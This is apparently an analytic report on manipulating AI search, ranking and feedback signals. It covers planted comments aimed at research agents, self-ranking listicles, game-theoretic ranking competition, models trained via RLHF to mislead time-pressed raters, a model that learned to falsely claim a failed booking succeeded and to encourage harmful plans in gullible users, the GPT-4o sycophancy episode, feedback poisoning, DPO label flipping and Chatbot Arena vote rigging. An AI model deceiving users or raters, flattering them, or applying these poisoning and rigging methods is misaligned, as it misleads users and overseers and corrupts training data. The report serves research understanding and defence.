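Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tried three kinds of defence. The simplest was to block eight sites that carry user-written content, which stops attacks that depend on those sites. They write in the abstract that this degrades the reports, but Co-STORM's average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The researchers warn that the quality scores, which came from an automated judge, may miss the loss of first-hand experience. For example, a runner with flat feet may learn more from other runners on Reddit than from a manufacturer's page. Blocking also misses any site with user-written content that isn't on the list.

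The second defence was to look for suspicious text before the agent used it. The researchers measured perplexity, which is how hard a passage is for a language model to predict. Some older attacks used strings of odd words, which have high perplexity. The planted comments had lower perplexity than normal Reddit comments, so a filter for high perplexity would have removed genuine comments and kept the planted ones. A filter for unusually low perplexity would do a little better. Given one planted and one genuine comment, it would pick the planted one about two times in three.

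Another option is to have a language model inspect each passage from a user-written site. The researchers estimated that this would increase the number of model calls by only 7% to 11%, but they gave no figure for how many planted comments it would catch.

The third defence compared finished reports. A report that named the fake brand was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on different questions were to each other. This is partly because only the first comparison held the question constant. Even so, one added sentence changes a long report very little, and a real operator wouldn't have a clean version to compare it with.

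### Companies that rank themselves first

The most common tactic is for a company to publish an article such as "The 10 Best Running Shoes of 2026" on its own site and put itself first. Search marketers call these articles self-promotional listicles. Ray says they worked because few pages had directly answered questions like "What are the best running shoes?", since most companies had been embarrassed to publish such biased articles. Some companies now agree to include each other in their lists, much as websites used to exchange links.

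AI search tools use such lists heavily. Ahrefs' *9 AI Search Myths, Debunked by 15 Million Data Points* reports that "best" lists made up 43.8% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in response to 750 prompts. That figure includes both independent lists and lists in which the publisher ranked itself first. One consultant, writing for Search Engine Land, describes adding his own website to a list of the best search agencies in Sydney. It appeared in AI tools' answers within two weeks.

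Ray calls the tactic a grey area. The articles aren't illegal or openly malicious, and a company may believe its product is the best. But many of the articles claim extensive research into competitors that the company probably never did. A reader who sees the company's name at the top of the page can allow for the bias, but an AI answer may repeat the ranking without any sign of the bias.

A citation may still not help the company. Ray, in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, studied Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above ordinary search results. She chose 100 questions like "best project management software" and collected the answers for April 15, May 15 and June 8, 2026, from an Ahrefs database. Eighty of the questions produced an AI Overview. Answers cited a company's self-ranking list in 323 cases, and in 224 of those (69%) the answer didn't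 recommend that company.

Ray's explanation is that Google changed its system and now recommends brands with a strong reputation elsewhere. But the lists alone could produce the same pattern. If ten small companies each put themselves first and a famous competitor second, the competitor gets ten mentions and each small company gets one. A model that favours the most frequently named brand will choose the competitor, even if Google has changed nothing. In one of Ray's examples, an answer about project management software cited lists by Wrike, Paymo, Celoxis and Kanbanchi but recommended Asana, Monday, ClickUp and Notion, which the lists also named.

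The 69% figure also doesn't show that the lists fail, because most companies would have gone unmentioned anyway. *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports data from Scrunch, which sells AI search tools. Answers that cited a brand's own list mentioned the brand 39% of the time and recommended it 7% of the time, compared with 19% and 4% for other answers. Brands whose lists were cited therefore went unrecommended 93% of the time, even though their recommendation rate was three quarters higher. This is a correlation, and engines may be more likely to cite lists from better-known brands.

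A controlled experiment would help separate these explanations. Ahrefs published 34 self-promotional lists on five domains and tracked 9,886 answers from four AI tools. After it published a list promoting its own conference, 43% of answers recommended a competitor's event instead. Without the rate before publication for comparison, that figure doesn't show whether the list helped the competitor.

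### Google's response

Google seems to have acted against sites with many such lists before it changed its written rules. Ray examined over 40 sites that began losing search traffic around January 20, 2026. Some had hundreds or thousands of articles that ranked the site's own brand first. Most had also published large amounts of AI-written text or other pages made for search engines, so the drop can't be attributed to the lists alone.

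Since Google clarified its policy on May 15, 2026, a site can lose its place in Google's search results for how it tried to influence an AI answer. The policy doesn't define when a biased list becomes manipulation, and it covers only Google, so a company can still publish such lists to influence ChatGPT's answers.

By early October, Google had also updated its spam-detection systems four times that year. According to a Search Engine Land headline alongside Goodwin's *Lily Ray on why shortcuts rarely win in SEO or AI search* (2026), the August spam update "hit rankings harder than normal".

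In October, Ray reported that AI Overviews were citing self-ranking lists 38% less. In her measurement of 100 business software queries, 83% of the answers that cited such a list did not recommend its publisher, up from 69% in June (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). Both changes would be expected if Google had started to discount the lists.

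Her evidence is limited to business software on one search engine, and that category has unusually many self-ranking lists. AI Overviews draw on ordinary search results, so the fall could be a side effect of lower rankings rather than a change in how the model treats the lists. Companies may also have deleted some of them. Ray noticed that Shopify was removing many of the more than 100 it had published. Rijo also points out that Ray has a commercial interest, because search consultants sell audits and recovery work to companies that Google has penalised.

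Other data suggest that list articles still do well in search. Indig's *Has Google demoted listicles?* (2026) analysed 5.32 million search results. Rijo's *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (2026) reports that, in this analysis, 55.1% of Google's top-ten results pages still included a list article, and the median list published by a vendor had gained 38% in traffic since January. This figure is unrelated to Ray's 38%. The two sets of findings are compatible. Google may have demoted the worst offenders while the remaining lists gained their visitors, and a page can gain search traffic while AI answers cite it less.

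On November 19 a post from Google's marketing publication told advertisers to "Stop the 'Top 10' listicle". Search Engine Journal's *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example* found that the article behind the post was about generic advice. Google's article suggests that a running shop make a video about why one customer's shoes collapsed, instead of publishing a list of ten things to consider. Some search marketers took the post as a warning to companies that rank themselves first in their own lists, but neither the article nor Google's May guide to its AI search features mentions this practice.

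## What competition for rank does to the text on the web

Many publishers now rewrite their pages to suit the same few search systems, so each ranking changes the pages that are ranked next. Researchers study this as a game, which in economics means a situation where each party's best choice depends on what the others do.

### A designer who expects gaming

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a simple case with one designer and one applicant. In its example, a school selects pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number is correlated with success at school. Parents who know this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

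The designer moves first and publishes a classifier f. An applicant whose real features are x then chooses which features x′ to present, so as to maximise:

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here c is the cost of changing x into x′. Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, and an applicant changes its features only if that costs less than 2. The designer anticipates this response and tries to choose an f that makes each decision right for the applicant's original features.

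In the earlier example, passing the filter earns a publisher 10 and each added point costs 4, so publishers will pay for at most 2.5 extra points. A designer who wants only pages with a true quality of 3 or more can therefore set the pass mark at 5.5. The passing pages then have an average quality of 4.0, the same as if gaming were impossible. But no page has a true quality above 5, so even the best publishers fail unless they game the filter. Those who pass spend an average of 6 of the 10 they earn.

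The higher mark also works only if everyone faces similar costs. A spammer who uses a language model to add points at a cost of 2 each could get a page of quality 1 over the mark and still profit.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a designer can efficiently find a nearly optimal classifier when costs are "separable", meaning that the cost of a change is the price of the new features minus the value of the old ones, or zero if that is negative. The number of books someone owns fits this pattern, since going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 books. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic because they make every change free in at least one direction. It takes work both to turn a product page into a list of questions and answers and to turn it back.

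For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so probably no method can do it quickly for every large problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore studies classifiers that are only locally optimal. Exact answers may not be necessary in practice. On review-spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed cost function was partly wrong.

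### Two publishers and two topics

A filter can accept every page that meets its standard, but only one page can rank first, so publishers competing for rank also have to respond to each other. Search engines traditionally follow the probability ranking principle, which orders pages by how likely each one is to be relevant to the query. For a fixed set of pages, this order serves searchers best under fairly mild assumptions. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, proved that the principle may no longer be the best rule when publishers change their pages in response to it.

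A page may have some sections with information found nowhere else, while its publisher cares mainly about searches that match the more ordinary sections. If the page ranks low for those searches, the publisher may delete the unusual sections to make the rest stand out, and people looking for that information can no longer find it.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 people search for help with running shoes. 75 want to know which pair to buy, and 25 want to know how to repair a pair. Two publishers each have one page, which can cover buying, repairs or both. A page on one topic satisfies everyone who reads it for that topic, while a page on both satisfies 80% of its readers on either topic. People read only the top result, equally relevant pages share first place evenly, and a publisher earns 1 for each reader its page satisfies. The table shows a publisher's earnings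 when the engine ranks by relevance.

| Publisher's page covers | Rival covers buying | Rival covers repairs | Rival covers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | 37.5 | 75 | 75 |
| Repairs | 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Both | 20 | 60 | 40 |

A publisher earns the most by covering only buying, whatever its rival does. Two publishers that both cover buying and repair earn 40 each. If one cuts its repair section, it ranks first for every buying search and earns 75, while the other drops to 20. The other then cuts its own repair section, which leaves each earning 37.5, less than at the start, and nobody can find out how to repair a shoe. The number of satisfied searchers rises from 80 to 95 after the first cut, then falls to 75 after the second.

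Now suppose the engine tosses a coin to order any two pages that cover the topic at all. When one page covers only buying and the other covers both buying and repair, the coin toss satisfies fewer searchers, 87.5 on average instead of 95. But a publisher that cuts its repair section no longer wins every buying search. Against a rival that covers both topics, it earns 37.5 by cutting the section and 40 by keeping it. Both publishers therefore keep their repair sections, and 80 searchers are satisfied instead of 75.

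The coin toss helps only because a page on both topics is nearly as good as a specialised one. If a page on both topics satisfied only half its readers, both publishers would stop writing about repairs under either rule.

Ben Basat and colleagues prove that ranking pages by relevance is the best rule when each page covers one topic and all publishers write equally well about everything. Other rules can be better when pages cover several topics, or when publishers write better about some topics than others. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) summarises the effect as a loss of topical diversity. In the model, nobody publishes anything false and the engine measures each page's relevance exactly, so removing spam or measuring relevance better wouldn't prevent the loss.

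### Copying the winners

Publishers don't know the ranking formula, but they can see which pages rank first. Kurland and Tennenholtz report that publishers tend to copy material from earlier winners, as theory predicts and small ranking competitions between students have confirmed. In the theory described in *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), copying the last winner limits how much publishers could regret their choice when they don't know what the ranker rewards, and no publisher gains by being the only one to stop. Copying can also spread a false claim from a winning page to its rivals.

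Language models can learn from rankings more systematically. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) had small models revise short documents, used a ranker to order the results, and trained the models to favour the kinds of revision that ranked highest. The training used only the order of the documents, yet the trained models consistently beat models that had only been given instructions. They also did well with rankers they hadn't trained on. If these results hold outside simulations, keeping a ranking formula secret will offer less protection than it used to.

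### Whether the competition settles down

Depending on the details of the game, competing publishers may eventually reach an equilibrium, where no publisher can gain by changing its page while the others keep theirs the same. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) proved that under relevance ranking, publishers who keep making profitable changes always reach one. Later models represent a page as a point in space and penalize publishers for moving away from what they originally wanted to write. With that penalty, giving the whole prize to the most relevant page can lead publishers to change their pages in an endless cycle.

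Suppose two shoe sites start with identical pages that are more than ten steps away from what searchers want. First place is worth 10 points, and a site loses 1 point for each step its page is from the original. One site takes a step toward what searchers want and wins. The other takes two steps and overtakes it, and they continue until the leader is nine steps from its original page. The rival could win only by going to ten steps, which would cancel the whole prize, so it returns to its original page. The leader can then move back to one step and still win, and the race begins again.

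*The Search for Stability* (2023) notes that ranking the closest page first is best for users while pages stay fixed, and proposes other rules that make the competition more stable. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, extend this work to AI answers. In their model, the system blends the pages closest to a question into an answer, sometimes adding knowledge of its own, and then gives each publisher a share of the credit. A publisher's payoff is:

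share of credit − λ × (distance from its original page)

The number λ sets how much publishers mind changing their pages. Dekel and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the credit:

- **Winner takes all.** The page closest to the answer gets all the credit. In simulations with five publishers, the competition almost never settled within 1,000 rounds.
- **Softmax**, a formula that gives closer pages a larger share without cutting off the rest. When the answer drew on every page, the competition settled in all the simulations, although the researchers also constructed cases where it never does.
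- **Linear.** A page's share rises in proportion to how much closer it is than its rivals' average. Dekel and colleagues prove that the competition always settles if the answer draws on every publisher's page.

The proof for the linear rule does not hold when the system uses only the few closest pages, as most AI search tools do. A publisher just outside that group can then gain a lot from a tiny change, much as it can under a winner-take-all rule.

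A stable system isn't always better for users. When the system combined its own knowledge with publishers' pages, winner-takes-all credit produced more relevant answers and citations than the two stable rules, because publishers moved further towards the question to win. This also took them further from what they had wanted to write. When the answer came entirely from publishers' pages, winner-takes-all gave less relevant answers than the other rules. Dekel and colleagues got these results using points on a plane and didn't test them on real text.

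### When everyone uses the same tactic

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested competition with real pages. They collected about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in six domains: retail, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. They had a language model rewrite documents using nine tactics, such as adding statistics or adopting a more authoritative tone, then measured how many places earlier an AI answer cited each rewritten document.

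Most of the tactics did little even when only one document used them. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, three of the 54 combinations of tactic and domain gave a statistically significant gain, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku none did. The largest gain, 0.36 places in retail, came from adding a summary at the top of the page. Moving a retail document to the top of the list given to the model raised it 2.77 places, so ordinary search ranking mattered far more than style.

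These results look much worse than the 40% gain in visibility reported in the original work on generative engine optimisation. Puerto and colleagues attribute the difference to the measure used. The earlier work's headline figures counted how many words of the answer drew on a page, and a page can supply more of those words without being cited earlier.

The researchers then increased the number of documents using the two best tactics from one in ten to all ten, and the average gain fell steadily towards zero. A page can rise three places only if others fall a total of three places, so if all ten pages trade places with each other, their average change is zero, however good the tactic is. Early adopters benefit at first, but once everyone has adopted a tactic, anyone who stops using it may fall behind.

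Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, responded by training a model to read the competing pages before choosing how to rewrite its own. Each query had five documents, so the average visibility score was about 20. A document rewritten with their method scored 32.6 when no competitor had rewritten anything, compared with 28.0 for the best earlier method. As competitors rewrote more of the documents, up to 80%, the new method's score fell more slowly than those of the alternatives, but these competitors used older tactics. If they all adopted the new method too, a document could still rise in citation rank only if another fell.

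### Twenty rounds of rewriting

Shrinking gains would matter less if competition at least made pages better. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated what happens to quality when publishers keep rewriting for a ranker that never changes. They took documents from Puerto and colleagues' six domains, using 20 queries in each, and ran 20 rounds of the following steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query five times in shuffled order, and the researchers averaged the results.
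2. A simple statistical model looked at 25 features, such as length, headings and number of citations. It picked the five that best separated the top 10% of documents from the rest.
3. Each document outside the top 10% had, on average, a 29% chance of being revised. GPT-5.4-mini moved it towards the winners' average on those five features, with instructions to keep the facts and invent nothing.
4. At the start and after every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

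Gao and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between a document's quality score and its similarity to the winners on the five features. A correlation of 1 would mean that documents more like the winners always had higher quality scores, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Domain | Correlation at start | Correlation after 20 rounds | Average quality at start | Average quality after 20 rounds |
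|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation fell in all six domains, by an average of 0.068. It was weak to begin with and didn't fall steadily. In news it was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start. Average quality hardly changed in most domains, so the rewriting mainly made the winning features a poorer guide to quality, as Goodhart's law would predict. The documents also didn't become much more alike, even though the first letters of CHASE stand for "content homogenization".

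Any repeated rewriting might weaken the correlation, so Gao and colleagues ran a control in which the rewriter targeted randomly chosen features. In retail, the correlation rose by 0.001 in the control but fell by 0.047 in the main experiment. In debate, it rose by 0.014 in the control but fell by 0.065 in the main experiment. In news, it fell by 0.036 in the control, about a third of the 0.104 drop in the main experiment, so some of the effect there may come from rewriting in general.

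The control supports the view that catering to the ranker's preferences causes the damage, but it covered only three domains, with three runs in each. The debate control also started with a correlation of just 0.009, so there was almost no correlation to lose.

The quality scores are another weak point because they came from a language model. Gao and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family so that it wouldn't just favor the same text as the ranker or the rewriter. But a different model may favor different text, and a growing gap between what two models favor could look like a growing gap between rank and quality. The judge also rated accuracy from the document alone, so it could easily miss plausible made-up content, which a separate check found in 3.4% of rewrites. Three people rated 60 of the documents, and their scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the judge's. That is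 reasonable agreement, but it leaves room for error when the effect is this small.

### What later crawls would contain

Ben Basat and colleagues point out that each ranking can change the pages available to later searches. The same should be true of later crawls, but none of these studies followed rewritten pages into a crawl or trained a model on them, so the effect on training data is an inference.

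If publishers delete sections that don't help them rank, later crawls will contain less of that material, and models trained on them will have less text about subjects like shoe repair to learn from. Older crawls would still contain the deleted sections, so a dataset that combines many years of crawls, as FineWeb does, should lose less than one built only from the latest.

Competition for rank could also make quality filters less accurate. If good and bad pages all adopt the same headings and summaries to rank higher, a filter that responds to style, like those in the Wikipedia-style rewriting experiment, may be worse at telling them apart. CHASE supports this only indirectly, because it tested a ranker, not a training filter.

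The size of either effect is hard to guess, since many pages, such as court records and personal diaries, don't compete for valuable searches. Researchers could look for the effect by checking whether pages that compete for commercial searches lose their unusual sections faster over successive crawls than other pages do.

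## How raters and user votes are misled or manipulated

Developers check many automatic quality signals against human ratings. But a rating is also a proxy for quality, because it records what looked good to one person in the time available.

Search companies pay quality raters to score results against written guidelines. Google uses these scores to judge whether a proposed change to its ranking systems improves results, so a low score doesn't directly demote the page. AI developers pay annotators to compare or grade model answers, then train reward models on these judgments. Chat products collect votes through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which developers use to compare versions of a model and sometimes as a reward signal. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known public comparison site, a visitor enters a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. These votes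 determine each model's leaderboard rank, and developers also train on them.

Paid raters usually have no stake in which answer wins, so they are mainly tempted to save effort, but some unpaid voters do have a stake.

### Time pressure and shortcuts

Raters paid by the task earn more by working faster, and checking an answer can take much longer than reading it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering.

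Their own experiment shows how unreliable hurried judgments can be. They hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each task consisted of a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them. The raters had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. The passages averaged roughly 3,700 words, so reading a typical one in full would have required more than 1,200 words a minute. Even before the researchers trained the model to win approval, the raters used all their time and still misjudged 41% to 43% of the answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

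For a second task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program to judge whether it was correct, and they could run the code. In a pilot, the raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts correlated at 0.59 with whether a program passed the benchmark's two easiest tests, but at only 0.49 with whether it was correct. Two raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other, so the easy tests predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater's verdict did.

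A rater can save even more time by asking a chatbot to do the rating. The dataset then records the chatbot's preferences as human ones, so a developer who uses it to check an automated judge is comparing one model with another. This can shift the scores, since a language model may rate more generously than people do, as it did in the experiment on Wikipedia-style rewriting. The shortcut would also be hard to detect, because a rater who only clicks on the better of two answers leaves no text to check for a chatbot's style.

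Wen and colleagues tried to encourage care by paying annotators $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one. A developer can only do this when it already knows the right answers, so the method doesn't work for the questions where it most needs annotators.

### Learning to persuade

If raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing one, a model can raise its score by becoming more convincing. Wen and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training a language model against a reward model. They used two models with 7 billion parameters, one for questions and one for programs, and three rewards:

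1. For questions, a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, which those people had given without a time limit.
2. Also for questions, a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.
3. For programs, a point for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate what the raters did.

The raters then judged outputs on 250 questions and 250 programming problems, without knowing whether each one came from the model before or after training. The last column covers only items that both versions got wrong.

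| Reward used in training | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' outputs were barely more correct than before in any of the three cases. With the first reward, the raters did worse than chance.

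When answering questions, the trained model learned to support wrong answers with more plausible invented evidence and more consistent arguments. On programming problems, it wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests a rater was likely to try. In one example, its program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easy to see.

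The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Reinforcement learning in itself doesn't explain it either, because when the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled raters far less often.

The programming result is less surprising than the others because the researchers had designed that reward to copy the raters' habits. The result with Chatbot Arena votes is more worrying because developers widely use such votes. The result with the first reward also suggests that giving annotators more time may not be enough alone. However, the models were small, they were tested on two kinds of task, and the raters who judged the results had tight time limits.

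Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem from the model's internal activity, using a small classifier called a probe. The probe had separated good from bad programs almost perfectly in a different model, which other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on this one.

### Targeting the users who can be fooled

A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will grade its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But users who vote in a chat product have often just told the model a lot about themselves.

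Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to play the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and trained it on the simulated users' votes on its replies. They then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process until the votes stopped improving.

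In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to vote against replies that mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users asked for support with harmful plans, such as returning to drug use, and approved of replies that encouraged those plans. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them.

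Most real users would presumably object to such replies, so the researchers repeated the second test with only 2% of users rewarding them. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It identified those users from background information implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the effect also appeared with other cues.

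Behaviour this narrow is easy to miss. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no users from that 2%. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model scored the same as before training.

The researchers tried two remedies:

- **Adding safety examples to the training data.** Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour declined little, but the model did better on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
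- **Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training.** This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying and more often steered users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users in these experiments and instructed some of them to reward harmful replies. They call their setting for advice on risky decisions unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training could do if such users exist, but not how common they are. The researchers argue that a small minority of such users is plausible and would be enough for training to have this effect.

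### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder form of this problem reached ChatGPT users in 2025. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the episode.

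The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user votes, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If votes make up a tenth of the total, the candid reply wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up four tenths, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

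OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but votes were among the reactions that OpenAI's A/B tests measured, so the test partly repeated the error in the training signal. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

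OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over a behaviour problem even when A/B tests look good. In the first post, it also said it would revise its use of feedback to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. It did not promise in either post to stop training on votes.

This is the best evidence here that votes can distort a widely used model, but it doesn't show how much the votes contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

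### False feedback from users

In these cases, the users and raters mostly gave their honest opinions, but anyone with an account can vote dishonestly. Developers have tended to consider this a small risk, since each user is one among many and can only react to what the model writes.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around the second limit. An attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up whenever it produces the false one. The random choice matters because the attacker can't approve a statement the model never makes, and approving one it always makes would teach it little.

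The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 1,800 ordinary feedback examples and 200 that promoted false claims about imaginary creatures. In multiple-choice tests, the model then chose the false claim 51% of the time, up from 5%. The rate reached 65% when the attacker also included the question the false claim was meant to answer.

The poisoned examples mostly failed to change the model's answers when it had to use its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, its answers about the creatures reverted to what it would have said before. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of its answers gave the false claim.

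Training on feedback can still teach a model new facts. When the researchers put false answers to plain questions directly into the data and marked them as approved, which an ordinary user couldn't do, the model repeated the falsehoods in 93% of its open-ended answers. Teaching the model indirectly, through a random choice, seems to be less effective.

The attack worked better when it promoted something the model already knew how to do. With 10% of the feedback poisoned, the model wrote code that turned off a standard security check in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Agreement with fake financial news rose from 34% to about 81% in multiple-choice tests. Agreement still reached 73% with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. As in the earlier experiments on backdoors in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share.

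Most of these tests used KTO, a training method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the model chose the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. They didn't test a commercial product, where the developer chooses which votes to train on and can limit how much any one user contributes.

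### Flipped preference labels

Someone with access to a stored dataset could do more damage by flipping its labels, so that the worse answer in a pair is marked as the better one. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) works out the effect of each flip for a simplified type of model trained with DPO.

In DPO, a comparison pulls the model towards the preferred answer with a strength of β(1 − p), where β is a setting and p is the probability that the training process currently gives to the recorded preference. Flipping that preference makes the comparison pull the other way with a strength of βp, for a total change of β(1 − p) + βp = β. Every flip therefore has a fixed effect, whatever the model has already learned, so an attacker can calculate in advance what a set of flips will do.

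The researchers used this to derive a minimum number of flips for steering the model to an exact target:

number of flips ≥ G / (2β)

G measures how strongly the clean data pull the model away from the attacker's target. If G is 10 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 50 flips. The attacker may need many more, because the dataset may not contain comparisons that push in the right direction. Finding the smallest set of flips that works is NP-hard in general, so Yang and colleagues developed two approximate methods and tested them on artificial data and a public dataset of human preferences. Success depended heavily on how much the effects of different comparisons overlapped.

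G adds up over the whole dataset, so an attacker will usually need more flips when there is more clean data. Hillel and colleagues found that extra clean feedback offered little protection, but they studied an attack with a different aim. Yang and colleagues' attacker wants to control the model's behaviour as a whole, and much of the clean data may counteract that. The attack Hillel and colleagues studied plants a specific claim, such as one about an imaginary creature or a particular fake headline. Ordinary feedback doesn't cover these subjects, so it does little to counteract the claim.

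### Rigging a public leaderboard

A high place on Chatbot Arena is good publicity for a model, which gives its developer or fans a reason to cast false votes. The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes against its rival, and a model with a 17-point lead about 52%.

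The site hides the models' names until after the vote, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that a model's answers can reveal its identity. The researchers collected many answers to the same questions from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on the words each model used. With well-chosen questions, the classifiers could identify most target models with over 95% accuracy. An attacker could then vote for the target whenever it appeared and abstain otherwise.

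In a simulation based on past votes, moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 false votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model there took 3,127. The target model rarely appeared, so the attacker had to ask about 65 questions for every vote. The totals were 45,000 questions for the second-ranked model and 206,000 for the fifth, and that much traffic would be hard to hide.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes how an attacker can waste fewer questions. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the rank of the model being promoted. The attacker can therefore use almost any pair, for example by voting against a close rival. In tests on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models, a few hundred new votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

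Both projects ran offline, so neither had to get past the live site's defences. The site already had bot protection, rate limits on voting and detection of malicious users, and its operators were adding logins and CAPTCHAs. In January 2025, the operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

### Testing many variants in private

A company can also climb the leaderboard without false votes, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers, including those who led the work, were at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

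Part of the advantage is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena, which runs the site, correctly replied that the difference was within the margin of error, about 20 points on each score. But a company that can choose to publish the higher score still benefits from that error.

The rest of the advantage comes from real differences between variants. The table compares the two sources, assuming that random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what those margins imply. In the last two columns, the variants' true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The lasting gain is the part of the advantage that remains after enough new votes.

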